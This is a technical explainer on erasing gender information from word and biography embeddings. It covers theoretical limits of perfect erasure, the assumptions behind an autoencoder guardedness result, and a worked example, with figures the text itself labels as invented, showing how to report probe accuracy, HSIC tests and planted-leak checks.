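*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives a guarantee against every predictor when the data has a known, finite set of possible vectors and each vector belongs to only one concept group. When the groups' probabilities differ, the eraser can't simply pair vectors across groups. Instead, it assigns codes at random, with probabilities chosen to give every group the same distribution of codes. This version may lose more of the other information, but the codes are still independent of the concept.

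The difficulty is knowing the distributions. Suppose the estimate for each of two balanced groups has a total variation error of at most $t$. The true distributions of the codes can then differ by at most $2t$, so the best possible accuracy is at most $\tfrac12 + t$. If $t$ is 0.03, for example, the limit is 53%. This limit would be useful if we could establish $t$, but that is extremely hard for vectors with hundreds of dimensions. For GloVe, the paper estimates the distributions with a standard smoothing method. It reports less leakage than other erasers but gives no guarantee.

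Even a complete list of vectors isn't enough to support a claim of erasure if their frequencies change. The eraser could pair each of the 7,500 male-biased GloVe words with a female-biased one and give both words the same code. The codes would then be independent of gender for a word drawn uniformly at random from the list. But in ordinary text, some words are much more common than others. If a male-biased word appears nine times as often as its partner, anyone who sees their shared code can guess "male" and be right 90% of the time.

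Simai and colleagues prove that their autoencoder can keep the full $H(X \mid A)$ bits under three assumptions: the original vector combines the concept with other content that is independent of it, reconstruction is perfect, and the erased vector is exactly independent of the concept. They call the result "perfect nonlinear guardedness". Because the theorem assumes the erased vector's independence and proves only retention, it is not evidence that a trained autoencoder has removed gender.

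Their measurements suggest that training comes close to these conditions without meeting them. The squared error in rebuilding biography vectors ranged from 0.0014 for DeepSeek to 0.0643 for Llama, and the larger DIAL tests still detected dependence.

Simai and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they gradually increased the correlation between a four-valued concept and the other content. Probe accuracy stayed near the chance level of 25% throughout, while the erased vectors gradually lost the correlated content and kept the rest. This suggests the method still works reasonably well when the first assumption fails. But with 2,000 test examples, the sampling error is about 1.9 points, so the simulation can't rule out small leaks.

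### A reporting example

Suppose researchers erase gender from biography vectors of 300 numbers each. They fit the eraser on one group of people, train six types of probe on another 100,000, and use a third group to choose the strongest probe. They then test on 20,000 new people, half of them women. The results in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
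| Strongest probe's accuracy on gender | 99.2% | 50.4% (95% interval 49.7% to 51.1%) |
| HSIC test, 500 shuffles | p = 0.002 | p = 0.31 |
| Profession accuracy | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy on whether the person has a degree | 88% | 87% |
| Rescaled neighbour overlap at k = 10; 100; 1,000; 10,000 | 1 at every size | 0.31; 0.38; 0.47; 0.56 |
| Neighbour purity at k = 10 (women; men) | 0.71; 0.70 | 0.502; 0.501 |

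Choosing the probe on separate data avoids the inflated score that comes from picking the best of six on the test set. The confidence interval applies to the chosen probe, not to the best possible one. The purity values for both women and men are within the sampling error for this many people.

To interpret the HSIC result, readers need to know which leaks the test could have detected. The researchers can find out by planting leaks in the erased vectors. They choose a random direction and shift all the women's vectors slightly along it, by an amount that would allow 53% accuracy on its own. They repeat this for 20 directions, and the test detects the leak in all of them. With a smaller shift that would allow 51% accuracy, it detects only three of the 20. The p-value of 0.31 is therefore good evidence against a simple shift of the larger size but weak evidence against one of the smaller size.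 Planting other leaks, such as fully revealing the gender of a few people, would show whether the test misses other kinds.

The paper could reasonably make this claim:

On new biographies from the same source, six types of probe trained on 100,000 people did not detect gender. An independence test also found no evidence of gender, and it would probably have detected a uniform shift large enough to allow 53% accuracy. Accuracy fell by seven points on profession and by one point on degrees. About a third of each person's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same.

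The results could not support a claim that gender is gone from the vectors or that no classifier can recover it. They also don't cover other populations, or recipients who could combine the vectors with other information about each person.

If one of the six probes had scored 52.0%, with an interval from 51.3% to 52.7%, the paper would have to report a leak. Chance-level results from the HSIC test and neighbour purity would show only that those methods had missed the leak.

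A company that uses the vectors only in its own logistic regression needs less evidence. To claim protection against linear predictors, it would need to show that linear probes do no better than a constant guess on new data, in either accuracy or cross-entropy.
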